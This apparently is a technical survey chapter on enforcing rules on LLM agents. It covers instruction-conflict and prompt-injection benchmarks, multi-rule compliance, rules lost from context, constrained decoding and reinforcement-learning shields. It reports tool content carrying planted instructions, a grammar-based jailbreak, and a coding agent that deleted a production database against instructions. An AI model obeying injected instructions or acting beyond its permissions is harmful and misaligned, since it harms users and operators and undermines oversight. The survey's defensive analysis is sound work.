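McCauley and colleagues built 2,323 test scenarios in which a higher-priority instruction conflicts with a lower-priority one. In 499, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, the user's request is harmless, but a tool returns content containing a planted instruction. Some of these run in simulated coding, retail and health-support environments where the model chooses its own tool calls. Programs grade most results, and a language model judges the criteria they cannot check. The team ran each of 32 model configurations five times.

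Average compliance was 84.6% when the conflict came from the user and 69.6% when it came from a tool. It also varied with the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | System prompt against user | User against tool content |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and stance | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Permitted arguments and targets of tool calls | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Format and wording | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
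| Limits on disclosure | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Whether a tool may be used | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Keeping to the user's task | Not tested | 66.6% |

Models were best at staying within permitted topics, which is hard to enforce with ordinary code. Among system rules, they were worst at obeying a ban on all tool calls. They complied only 53.2% of the time, although a developer can get full compliance by not connecting any tools. The shop's $500 limit is a rule on arguments, and compliance with those rules averaged 91.5%, which is fairly good but still far below what a gate achieves.

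These failures seem to come mostly from the conflicts rather than a general inability to do the tasks. In control scenarios without a conflict, the same models succeeded 96.6% of the time on the system-prompt track and 98.3% on the tool track. The models also did not get high scores mainly by refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 passes on the tool track, a judge rated about 96% of the tasks as fully or substantially complete.

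Overall scores varied widely between models, from 32.9% to 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% in every category of the tool track, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B scored 5.4% overall on that track. A model's score on one track also doesn't reliably predict its score on the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool content.

The wording of the prompt also affects compliance. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with system rules from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct requests. On the tool track, a detailed warning about untrusted content raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. The benefit of the warning depended heavily on the model, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that protected one model will protect its replacement. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both scored about 31% without the warning, but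 with it Grok rose to 88.9% and Nova to 35.2%.

Even the perfect score on the tool track supports only an estimate of the violation rate. If the 1,824 scenarios were independent draws from real traffic, zero failures would still be compatible with a violation rate of about 0.16%. But the scenarios are fixed templates, written without regard to the model under test. Someone who can keep rewording a message after each refusal is a harder test, and a high score on fixed templates is only weak evidence of how the model would do against such a person.

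### Adding more rules

Real system prompts contain many rules, and a reply has to satisfy all of them. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. The benchmark includes 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, which introduce one, two or three format rules. The model writes the last reply, and a program checks whether it satisfies every rule. To make sure the tasks were possible, the team kept only conversations where a strong model succeeded in at least one of eight attempts.

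On average, 33.5% of the 14 tested models solved a task with one rule, 21.7% solved a task with two, and 13.7% solved a task with three. The one-rule figure is low because of the choice of rules, some of which are odd, such as requiring the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Models did much better on a second set of tasks with ordinary requirements, such as keeping a persona, and satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements. But those tasks had almost seven requirements on average, and models satisfied all of them in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model.

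The decline comes almost entirely from having to satisfy all the rules at once. Models satisfied between about 33% and 40% of individual format rules, however many there were. Every model did better than it would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two rules and 6.0 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to failures clustering in the same difficult tasks.

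Letting a model reason before it answers helped considerably, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but responses from the Qwen3.5 models grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Getting a model to follow a prompt rule reliably can therefore make every reply more expensive, even though the rule itself is easy to write.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested whether a rule becomes harder to follow when the prompt contains more rules about other things. They asked 17 models to write documents from an outline, with separate rules for each section. They held the number of rules in one section constant, added rules elsewhere, and measured that section's score. With each step up in the number of rules elsewhere, the score fell by 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 5.5% for the small model GPT-5 nano.

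This result and the one from the first benchmark, ComplexIF, can both be true. In ComplexIF, most models, strong or weak, lost about two-thirds of their pass rate between one rule and three, but a single missed rule fails the whole task. Goldstein and colleagues instead score the share of rules that a document satisfies. A model could handle each rule about as well as before and still become less likely to satisfy all of them as the number of rules grows.

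Several frontier models lost their advantage over the small model, GPT-5 nano, when rules applied to the entire document instead of one section. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.96 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score as GPT-5 nano. Kimi K3 kept a clear lead with 0.84, down from 0.95. A language model judged part of the output and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so small differences mean little. The lower scores matter for the shop because its rules apply to everything the agent writes.

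Models have similar trouble with nested format rules, which apply to parts within parts, such as a word limit for each item of a list inside a JSON object. In *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026), the best of seven models satisfied every rule in only slightly more than half of the prompts. Developers can often get this kind of structure from constrained decoding instead.

### Rules that drop out of the context

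All of these tests assume that the rule is in front of the model. In long sessions that may no longer be true. An agent accumulates messages, logs and tool results until they exceed the context window, and the harness then has to decide what to leave out or summarise. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, examines how a rule can get lost in this process, and distinguishes three ways:

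- **Eviction:** the harness drops the message that contains the rule.
- **Weakening:** a summary keeps a vaguer version. "Delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" may become "clean up artifacts when appropriate", which permits more than the original did.
- **Misbinding:** the rule survives but now refers to the wrong thing, such as a different file or customer.

A rule in the prompt can also be lost without an attacker. If a manager tells the refund agent in the morning to hold all refunds on one order until the fraud team replies, the harness may have removed that message as old history by the afternoon, after fifty more complaints. The $500 limit would probably remain in the prompt because it is in the system prompt, which harnesses usually keep.

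Santos-Grueiro tested this difference by replaying recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen (1,672 snapshots) and OpenHands (324 snapshots). For each snapshot, he placed a rule either in a protected position, such as the system prompt, or in an early message, and then varied how much of the available space other text took up. Rules in protected positions always survived, but rules in ordinary messages often did not. Under one AutoGen setting that limits tokens, they were gone once the other text reached 75% of the space. One OpenHands setting dropped them when space ran short, and another replaced them with weaker summaries.

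It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The pressure in the experiment was artificial, and the original recordings had never used more than about 11% of the available space. Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. In a separate test with five models, none of 90 runs produced an unsafe proposal, even where the rule was missing or damaged. A model may avoid deleting files even without an explicit ban, but it is less likely to follow an arbitrary rule it has lost, such as a refund limit, because it can't infer the limit.

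Xu and colleagues found no sign within ten turns of a separate problem, models forgetting rules that are still in the context. Models followed rules from the first turn as reliably as recent ones. They note that accuracy did fall over 50-turn conversations in another benchmark, SEQUOR.

A fairly simple remedy for lost rules is for the harness to check, before each call to the model, that all active rules fit into the context, and to stop if they don't. In 48 test cases where the rules competed for limited space, a harness that re-inserted the active rules as well as it could continued with an incomplete set in 25. With the check, it halted in those 25 cases instead. Such a check can guarantee that the model receives the rules, but whether the model follows them is still a matter of probability.

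### Prompt rules in deployed products

Developers rely on prompt rules even in products that can do serious damage. Of the 14 policy layers in the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 5 depend on the model's own compliance. These include the CLAUDE.md files that users write for the coding agent Claude Code, the rules files of the code editor Cursor, and the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin. The survey describes this as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". The benchmark results suggest that this is too harsh, since some models follow such rules very often, but the survey is right that prompt rules don't guarantee compliance.

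The pattern arises because most users can write rules only in natural language. Stricter enforcement usually requires a configuration file, a policy language or administrator rights, so the least technical users get the weakest protection. Automatic translation into formal rules would help, but the survey cites one system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints. Many products combine prompt rules with stricter enforcement. Claude Code, for example, also has a list of blocked commands that ordinary code enforces.

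The best-known failure occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. This appears to be the incident that Baracaldo cites, in which the agent had clear instructions not to make any changes. The survey traces the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. The instruction made a deletion less likely, but the configuration still allowed it. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted the database even if it had ignored the instruction.

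### What prompt rules are good for

Prompt rules are still useful. They add only a few tokens to each call, and a developer can change one in minutes without deploying new code. They can also express aims that no program can check. The shop may want its agent to be patient with upset customers, to avoid promising delivery dates it isn't sure of, and to use common sense when a case fits no category. A sentence in the prompt will usually improve all of these, and the high compliance with limits on topic and stance suggests that current models follow such guidance well. The realistic alternative for these aims is another probabilistic mechanism, such as a learned monitor, which needs its own testing and adds its own errors.

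Prompt rules are also useful where a stricter mechanism exists. A gate will block every refund above $500 whether or not the prompt states the limit. But without the limit in its prompt, the agent will keep proposing refunds that the gate blocks, and may already have promised the customer the money. If the prompt states the limit and explains how to hand larger cases to a human, most conversations never reach the gate. Reducing attempts matters even more with a monitor that sometimes misses violations. If the agent attempts a violation in 1% of conversations and the monitor misses one attempt in 20, 0.05% of conversations end in a violation. A prompt rule that cuts attempts to 0.1% lowers this to 0.005%, provided the monitor doesn't miss a larger share of the remaining attempts. It may well miss a larger share when an attacker is involved, because a message that gets the agent to break the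 rule can also cause errors in a monitor that reads it.

Stating a rule in two places creates a small maintenance problem. If the shop lowers the gate's limit to $400 and forgets to update the prompt, the agent will offer customers $450 refunds that it cannot pay. Generating both limits from the same setting avoids this.

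## Constrained decoding

If the shop's prompt asks for JSON, the model may still write a friendly sentence before the opening brace, and the program that reads the reply will fail. Constrained decoding makes such output impossible. Before the software picks each token, an engine removes every token that could no longer lead to a valid text.

### Masking one token at a time

The developer supplies a schema or a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts. The set of all texts that the rules allow is the language L. The engine compiles the rules into an automaton, like the two-state one for the confidentiality rule. A fixed number of states is enough for simple patterns such as dates and order numbers. JSON objects can be nested to any depth, so an automaton for JSON also needs a stack to record which brackets are still open.

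Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, set out formally what then happens for every token:

1. Run the model to get a probability p(v) for each token v in the vocabulary.
2. Find the set A of admissible tokens. A token is admissible if the text so far, followed by that token, is the beginning of some text in L. The end-of-sequence token is admissible only if the text so far is already in L.
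3. Set the probability of every token outside A to zero (the masking step).
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again: q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), where the sum runs over all w in A.
5. Pick a token according to q, append it and advance the automaton.

Suppose the refund tool takes a single number, and the agent has just written the field name and the colon. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

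| Candidate token | Model's probability | Admissible | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 45% | Yes | 60% |
| 250 | 30% | Yes | 40% |
| about | 15% | No | 0% |
| $ | 10% | No | 0% |

The result will be a well-formed number, but masking has also made a $900 refund more likely, because the schema in this example doesn't limit the amount.

### Tokens and grammar symbols

Grammars consist of symbols such as a quotation mark, a comma or a number, while a model's tokens are character sequences common in ordinary text, so token boundaries rarely match symbol boundaries. One token may contain a space and a quotation mark, and one long number may take several tokens.

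An engine that admits only tokens matching a single grammar symbol still produces valid JSON, but it removes many of the tokens a model would normally use to write it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) measured how this naive masking affects accuracy on school maths problems with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5% of the problems without constraints and 30.8% with naive masking. It solved 41.8% with an engine that also admitted "bridge tokens", which span several symbols. Such an engine runs each token through the automaton character by character and admits it if the automaton can process every character.

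Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, since some models have more than 100,000 tokens. Current engines do most of this checking in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that at any given point in a grammar, most tokens are either always or never admissible, whatever is on the stack. The engine stores these results and checks only the few remaining tokens during generation. Agents make this harder because each request may come with different tools, sometimes hundreds of them. XGrammar-2 therefore reuses stored results for parts that several schemas share, and computes many others only when generation reaches the relevant point. It compiles tool schemas more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost no delay overall.

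Other engines reduce the number of checks. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that a grammar treats identically, which cuts the engine's overhead by a factor of 9 to 45. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) replaces the token-by-token checks with a single check of the parser's stack. It computes masks up to 30 times faster than earlier methods for JSON schemas and up to 700 times faster for programming languages.

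The way a developer writes a grammar can also affect speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always produce the same token masks. In one of their examples, however, the work per token stays constant under one grammar but grows with the square of the text's length under an equivalent but ambiguous one.

### What the guarantee covers

If the engine computes the admissible set correctly and generation ends with the end-of-sequence token, the output is always in L, whatever the prompt or model weights. This is because the engine allows only tokens that leave the text extendable to a string in L, and it allows the end-of-sequence token only when the text is already in L.

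The model is therefore not in the trusted base. Even a network with random weights would produce valid JSON, and no customer's message can make the agent produce anything else. The trusted base contains the engine, the schema, the table that maps tokens to characters, and the software that applies the mask. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the decoding procedure but not termination or meaning.

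Engines can have errors. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes an earlier method that could accept a long token because it started correctly, even though its ending was invalid. Engines also differ in which features of JSON Schema they support. If an engine skips a feature it doesn't support, the output conforms to a looser schema than the one the developer wrote. An easy safeguard is to check the finished output against the full schema with a separate program.

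Termination is a more common problem. A length cap can cut off a reply in the middle of an object, though this failure is easy to detect because any parser will reject the text. If the grammar allows strings of any length, the model can also repeat the same phrase inside a string forever, because masking doesn't force it to close the quotation mark.

Masking therefore doesn't ensure that the model ever completes the text, which is a liveness property. The engine can ensure completion within a token limit, however, because it controls every token. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) estimates in advance the minimum number of tokens each grammar symbol needs. During generation, the engine adds up the minimums for everything still open and removes any token that would leave too few tokens to finish. If three tokens remain and closing the current string and object takes two, the model cannot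 start a nested list. If the initial limit is large enough, the output is complete and valid. It can still be poor, for example if an explanation stops mid-sentence, so Kato and Tarashima combine the method with search techniques that compare several continuations.

A mask can also remove output that the developer needs. As *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out, some models start a tool call with a special tag. If the engine enforces a JSON schema from the first token, the mask blocks that tag and the model can't call any tools. The refund agent would then have to answer without looking up the order. XGrammar-2 avoids this by allowing free text until the model writes a tag, then enforcing that tag's schema.

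### Valid outputs with the wrong probabilities

Masking removes invalid texts, but it also changes how likely the valid ones are relative to each other. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The seventeen valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1.

If the model picks each digit with probability 1/2, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, and the conditional probability of each valid string is (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17. With masking, both digits are admissible at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0. The string 00000 therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets 1/32.

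Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. Let αₜ be the total probability of the admissible tokens at step t, before masking. A valid text x of n tokens then has the probability

q(x) = p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so q = (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. The more masking has to intervene while a text is generated, the more it inflates that text's probability.

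Masking can produce valid but wrong code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", an old name that no longer exists, and 19.21% to the correct new name, "linalg.matrix_rank". With masking, its most likely answer was "matrix_power", a different function, whose probability rose from 0.20% to 57.70%. The engine allowed "matrix_" because some existing names start that way. It then blocked "rank", but the model could no longer switch to the new name.

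### Correcting the probabilities

The exact correction weights each admissible token by the chance of finishing validly after it. Write r(s) for the probability that the model, generating freely from text s, ends up with a text in L. The corrected probability of token v is proportional to

p(v) × r(s followed by v)

In the binary example, r is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32, so the model outputs 0 first with the correct probability, 1/17.

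Nobody can compute r exactly for a real model, because r is a sum over all valid continuations. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, and the model's probability for each one depends on all the text before it. The engine would need this sum for every admissible token at every step.

One exact method that avoids r is to let the model write freely, discard invalid texts and try again. This works well if most attempts are valid, but if only one in 1,000 is, it takes 1,000 attempts on average. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead describes generating with masking and accepting each result with a probability equal to the product of its α values. In the binary example, this accepts 00000 one time in 16 and always accepts every other string, which restores the correct ratio. Every attempt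 is valid, but the expected number of attempts still grows as valid texts become rarer under the original model.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distortion, which grows without limit as the model's probability of producing a valid text approaches zero. They call the bias universal, but the theorem only states that some model and some set of valid texts reach the bound. It doesn't give the size of the distortion for a particular model and schema.

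AdapTrack goes back and changes earlier tokens. When the engine rules out "rank", AdapTrack recalculates the probability that the model should have started with "matrix". That probability falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps "matrix" only about 0.9% of the time and otherwise picks another beginning. On real code that used TensorFlow, another software library, this improved accuracy by up to 38.93% relative to ordinary masking. The largest gains on two general programming benchmarks were 7.84% and 6.42%, so the matrix example is probably more extreme than most.

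Özgü and colleagues estimate r with a small trained model. They generate 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, record whether each is valid, and train the estimator to predict validity from the automaton's state and the candidate token. The estimator only reweights admissible tokens, so the guarantee still holds. On 12 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the simpler of two full versions came at least as close to the model's true conditional distribution as masking did. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for a method that resamples repeatedly. Results for database queries were mixed, and masking remained the most faithful on one of the four. These tests measured how closely outputs followed the model's own preferences, which is useful only to the extent that those preferences are good.

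### Effects on answer quality

Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and logic. Their main score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. Masking often raised this score. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 13.3% when the prompt asked for the format and 49.4% with masking. On a task that required formal logic notation, no model scored above 1% with the prompt alone, while masking brought scores to between 14.8% and 23.2%. The largest model was already good enough at the school maths format that masking lowered its score from 91.1% to 86.4%.

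Masking looks much worse when only the answer is scored. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of harder problems. In the last column, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, which stays in its context while it produces the masked output.

| Model | Format requested in the prompt, no masking | Same prompt with masking | Draft first, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
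| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses to low α values. A model that would begin with "Ok" gives an opening brace very little probability, so forcing the brace makes the model continue from text it would rarely have produced. A draft reduces this distortion by making the JSON tokens more likely.

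Lost reasoning may also explain part of the drop. In the paper's worked example, the schema has a single field for the final answer, so a masked model can't work through the problem first. A draft gives the model room to reason but also raises α, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In either case, the practical advice is to let the model reason in free text and start masking only at the final answer. This uses extra tokens, and for the larger Qwen models it recovered less than half of the loss. All six models are small by current standards, so the size of these losses is weak evidence of how much frontier models would lose.

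### Asking for the format in the prompt

Instead of masking, many developers put the schema in the prompt, check the reply with a program and ask again if the reply fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) examined 3,997 such attempts by nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The task was to answer questions in three steps (identify the entities, gather facts, answer), each with its own schema. After a failure, the model received the error message and had up to three more attempts.

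| Model | Attempts that failed | Still invalid after removing code fences | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 44.2% | 142 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | 9.6% | 82 of 82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 16.0% | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 13.6% | 69 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | 5.3% | 84 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 84 of 84 |
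| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 4.1% | 85 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | 3.5% | 82 of 82 |

Many failures were trivial. A code fence is a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code, and a strict parser rejects JSON inside one. The prompt forbade fences, but Haiku 4.5 used them in all 475 of its first attempts. At the first step, none of its 166 first attempts were valid as received, but 144 were valid once the fence was removed, which takes one line of ordinary code.

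At the second step, removing the fence made only 21 of 166 outputs valid. The fences had hidden other violations, mostly of length limits. For example, the model exceeded the schema's 250-character limit for one field. Haiku 4.5 usually dropped the fences after an error message, but that message reported only the JSON syntax error, so the model received the length error one attempt later. All 24 of its incomplete runs ended with a text that was too long.

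Other models had different problems. When GPT-4o failed, it usually returned the schema itself instead of data that fits it. GPT-5.6 models mainly got identifiers wrong. One of them wrote "888_7th_avenue" for a street address, although identifiers had to start with a letter.

Verma did not test constrained decoding, so the study doesn't show how much masking would have helped. An engine that supports the relevant features would have prevented the fences, the long texts and the malformed identifiers, but the values would not necessarily have been good. Once a string reaches 250 characters, the engine allows only a closing quotation mark, even in mid-sentence. If an identifier must start with a letter, the model will write one that does, but perhaps not the one another program expects.

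Checking finished replies gives the same assurance as masking for every reply that passes, but it can take more attempts and can fail to finish a run. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough without failures, and 24 runs produced no answer. For the best models, which failed in around 4% of attempts and completed every run, checking and retrying is a reasonable choice. It also works with any provider and can enforce conditions that JSON Schema cannot express, such as a count that must match the length of a list. In Verma's data, every reply that reached these cross-field checks passed them.

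### From grammar towards meaning

A programming language's grammar can ensure that brackets match and statements have the right form, but not that a program uses only variables it has defined, because that depends on the rest of the program. Li, Rahili and Zhao built an engine that also tracks which variables exist and what type each has, such as number or text, as the model writes a program. Where the program needs a number, the engine allows only expressions that produce one. They mention concurrent work that enforces the types of the programming language TypeScript in a similar way.

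One constrained decoding method generates scripts for new spells in a computer game while people play, where a faulty script could crash the game. The method uses a restricted language that has no recursive functions or references to missing objects, and that limits loops. A proof shows that every script the method successfully generates will terminate and run without errors in the game. This exact guarantee about a program's behaviour is possible because the language allows only programs simple enough for such a proof.

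The generation process itself has no such guarantee. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, the only failures occurred when the model repeated itself until it hit the limit of 1,500 tokens. The constraints also slowed generation from 18.9 tokens per second to 7.6. A script can run and pass every type check but still be bad, for example if its spell heals the enemy it should poison. When both systems could retry after errors, unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced slightly more sets of spells in the top quality range (38 of 80, against 33), though the judge was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

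The shop has the same problem with a refund of 900, because a schema that requires only a number in that field accepts it. If the engine supports numeric limits, the shop can set a maximum of 500 to stop the model from writing 900. But if the model writes numbers digit by digit, the engine will allow "9" and then "90", since both are below the limit, and block only the last zero. The customer may then get $90, an amount that nobody intended. It would be better for the agent to recognise that the case exceeds its authority and pass it to a human.

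Other conditions depend on facts outside the text, such as what the customer paid or whether the order already has a refund. Even for a fixed limit, a gate that checks the value when the call executes also covers calls that never passed through the masking engine.

### Who writes the schema

The guarantee holds whatever the customer writes, but only if the customer cannot change the schema. A malicious schema can produce the wrong format, and *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can also defeat a model's safety training, with success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% on flagship models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

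The schema therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the engine that enforces it. The shop should write its schemas itself and store them where neither customers nor the agent can edit them. Tool schemas from outside suppliers need the same review as any other code the shop installs, including when a supplier updates them.

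## Shields from safe reinforcement learning

Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) repeatedly picks an action and its environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. Through trial and error, the agent learns a policy, or rule for picking actions, that earns as much reward as possible. An action can comply with every rule when the agent takes it but still let someone else force a violation later. A shield looks ahead and blocks such actions.

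A reinforcement learning agent has to try new actions to gather information, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent that learns to drive this way will crash many times, and nothing guarantees that its final policy won't crash too. To address this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing in advance which actions could make a safety violation unavoidable, and withholding them from the agent during and after training.

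### The game behind a shield

The construction starts from a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The paper's main example is a 100-litre hot water tank, where an agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. For closing the valve, the timing rule is

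G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

A program translates the whole specification into an automaton like the one for the confidentiality rule.

The developer also supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes what the environment can do. In the tank, an open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy use. It can be coarse but must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. If it also includes events that never happen, the only harm is that the shield may block safe actions.

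Combining the two automata gives a safety game between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the agent, which picks the next action. The agent wins if play never reaches a state that violates the specification. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. A program finds it by elimination:

1. Start with all states in which no violation has occurred.
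2. Remove every state where the environment has a move after which no action leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

If the game is in state g and the environment produces observation l, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state.

The tank game has 602 states, most of them winning. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, the tank could hold 98 two seconds later. Keeping the valve open could then make the tank overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so a monitor that intervened only at that point would have no compliant action left.

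### A budget with delayed charges

Suppose the shop gives a purchasing agent $500 and requires that its balance never fall below zero. Each software subscription costs $100 now, and the supplier may later make one further charge of up to $300. The agent has no income and cannot cancel a subscription or refuse a charge.

Let b be the balance and n the number of subscriptions whose later charge is still open. States with b < 0 are violations. The first round of elimination removes states with n ≥ 1 and b < 300, where a single charge could overdraw the account. The next round removes states with n ≥ 2 and b < 600, where a single charge could lead to one of the states already removed. Repeating this leaves the winning region b ≥ 300n.

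| Proposed action | Balance afterwards | Possible later charges | Worst final balance | Check on present balance | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subscription | $400 | $300 | $100 | Allow | Allow |
| Second subscription | $300 | $600 | −$300 | Allow | Refuse |

The balance check would even allow five subscriptions, leaving the agent with no money and up to $1,500 in future charges. A check that looked one charge ahead would still allow the second subscription, since $300 covers any single charge. The shield blocks that subscription because both charges could arrive.

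The refusal depends on the model. If the first supplier confirms that it will make no further charge, n returns to zero, and the agent can buy another subscription. If the agent could always cancel before a charge fell due, the second subscription would have been safe. In this example, a programmer who saw the problem could write the game's solution, b ≥ 300n, by hand. Solving the game is more useful when several rules and delays interact and the right condition is hard to guess.

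### Before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the post-posed shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Post-posed shields work with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. This suits a team that uses a language model it did not train. The equivalent of a preemptive shield would be removing a tool from the list the model receives, much as constrained decoding removes tokens.

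The replacement action must be chosen carefully for a language model. In the basic construction, it can be any safe action fixed in advance. This works for a valve, but a conversational agent whose purchase is replaced by a different one may tell the customer something false. The natural replacement is to do nothing and return an error message, if doing nothing is safe. Because a shield can act, it can also enforce some deadlines that a halting monitor cannot. If the shop requires an answer within 24 hours, the shield can send a fixed holding reply shortly before the deadline, provided that such a reply counts as an answer.

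The paper's experiments covered simple robots, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a robot avoiding walls and bombs on a 9-by-9 grid, 0.6 seconds for one avoiding a moving opponent on a 15-by-9 grid, 2 seconds for the car and less than a second for the tank. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's performance. Agents controlling the tank reached the best policy with or without a shield, but considerably faster with one. These are small problems with well-understood rules, so the results show that the method works as designed but give little evidence of how far it scales.

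Training with a shield doesn't make it safe to remove the shield later. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments, once the shield was removed after training, they behaved less safely than agents trained without one. This happened even when the shielded agents were penalized for blocked actions.

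### What the proof assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every sequence of events under the shield satisfies the specification. They also prove that the shield never blocks an action needlessly. For every blocked action, there is an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking the action would make a later violation possible whatever the agent did next. The proofs don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent is outside the trusted base. They do rely on four conditions:

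- The abstraction is sound, so the real environment never does anything that the abstraction excludes.
- The shield observes the environment accurately. If a bank reports a balance of $700 when the account holds $400, the shield will allow a purchase it should refuse.
- A safe action is always available. Elimination ensures this within the model, but the action also has to work in reality.
- The game starts in the winning region. If the agent had $500 and two open charges when the shield was installed, no shield could guarantee a positive balance.

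The construction also treats the game as won if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense in a proof whose guarantee doesn't cover such environments, but in a deployed system it would usually be better to stop the agent and alert someone.

### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, unless the agent could still prevent the violation later. In an uncertain environment, this may rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore bases the shield on a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The shield computes the probability that an action leads to a violation and blocks the action if that probability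 exceeds a threshold set relative to the safest action available. Because the threshold is relative, the shield always allows at least one action.

Computing these risks in advance for every state quickly becomes impractical, since the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. The online shields of Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate them while the agent runs, and only for states that it might reach soon. A calculation can take arbitrarily long, so the agent must be able to wait. Each calculation also covers only the next k steps, so the shield can let the agent enter a state where every action is risky. In the subscription example, a shield whose k steps covered only one later charge would allow the second subscription.

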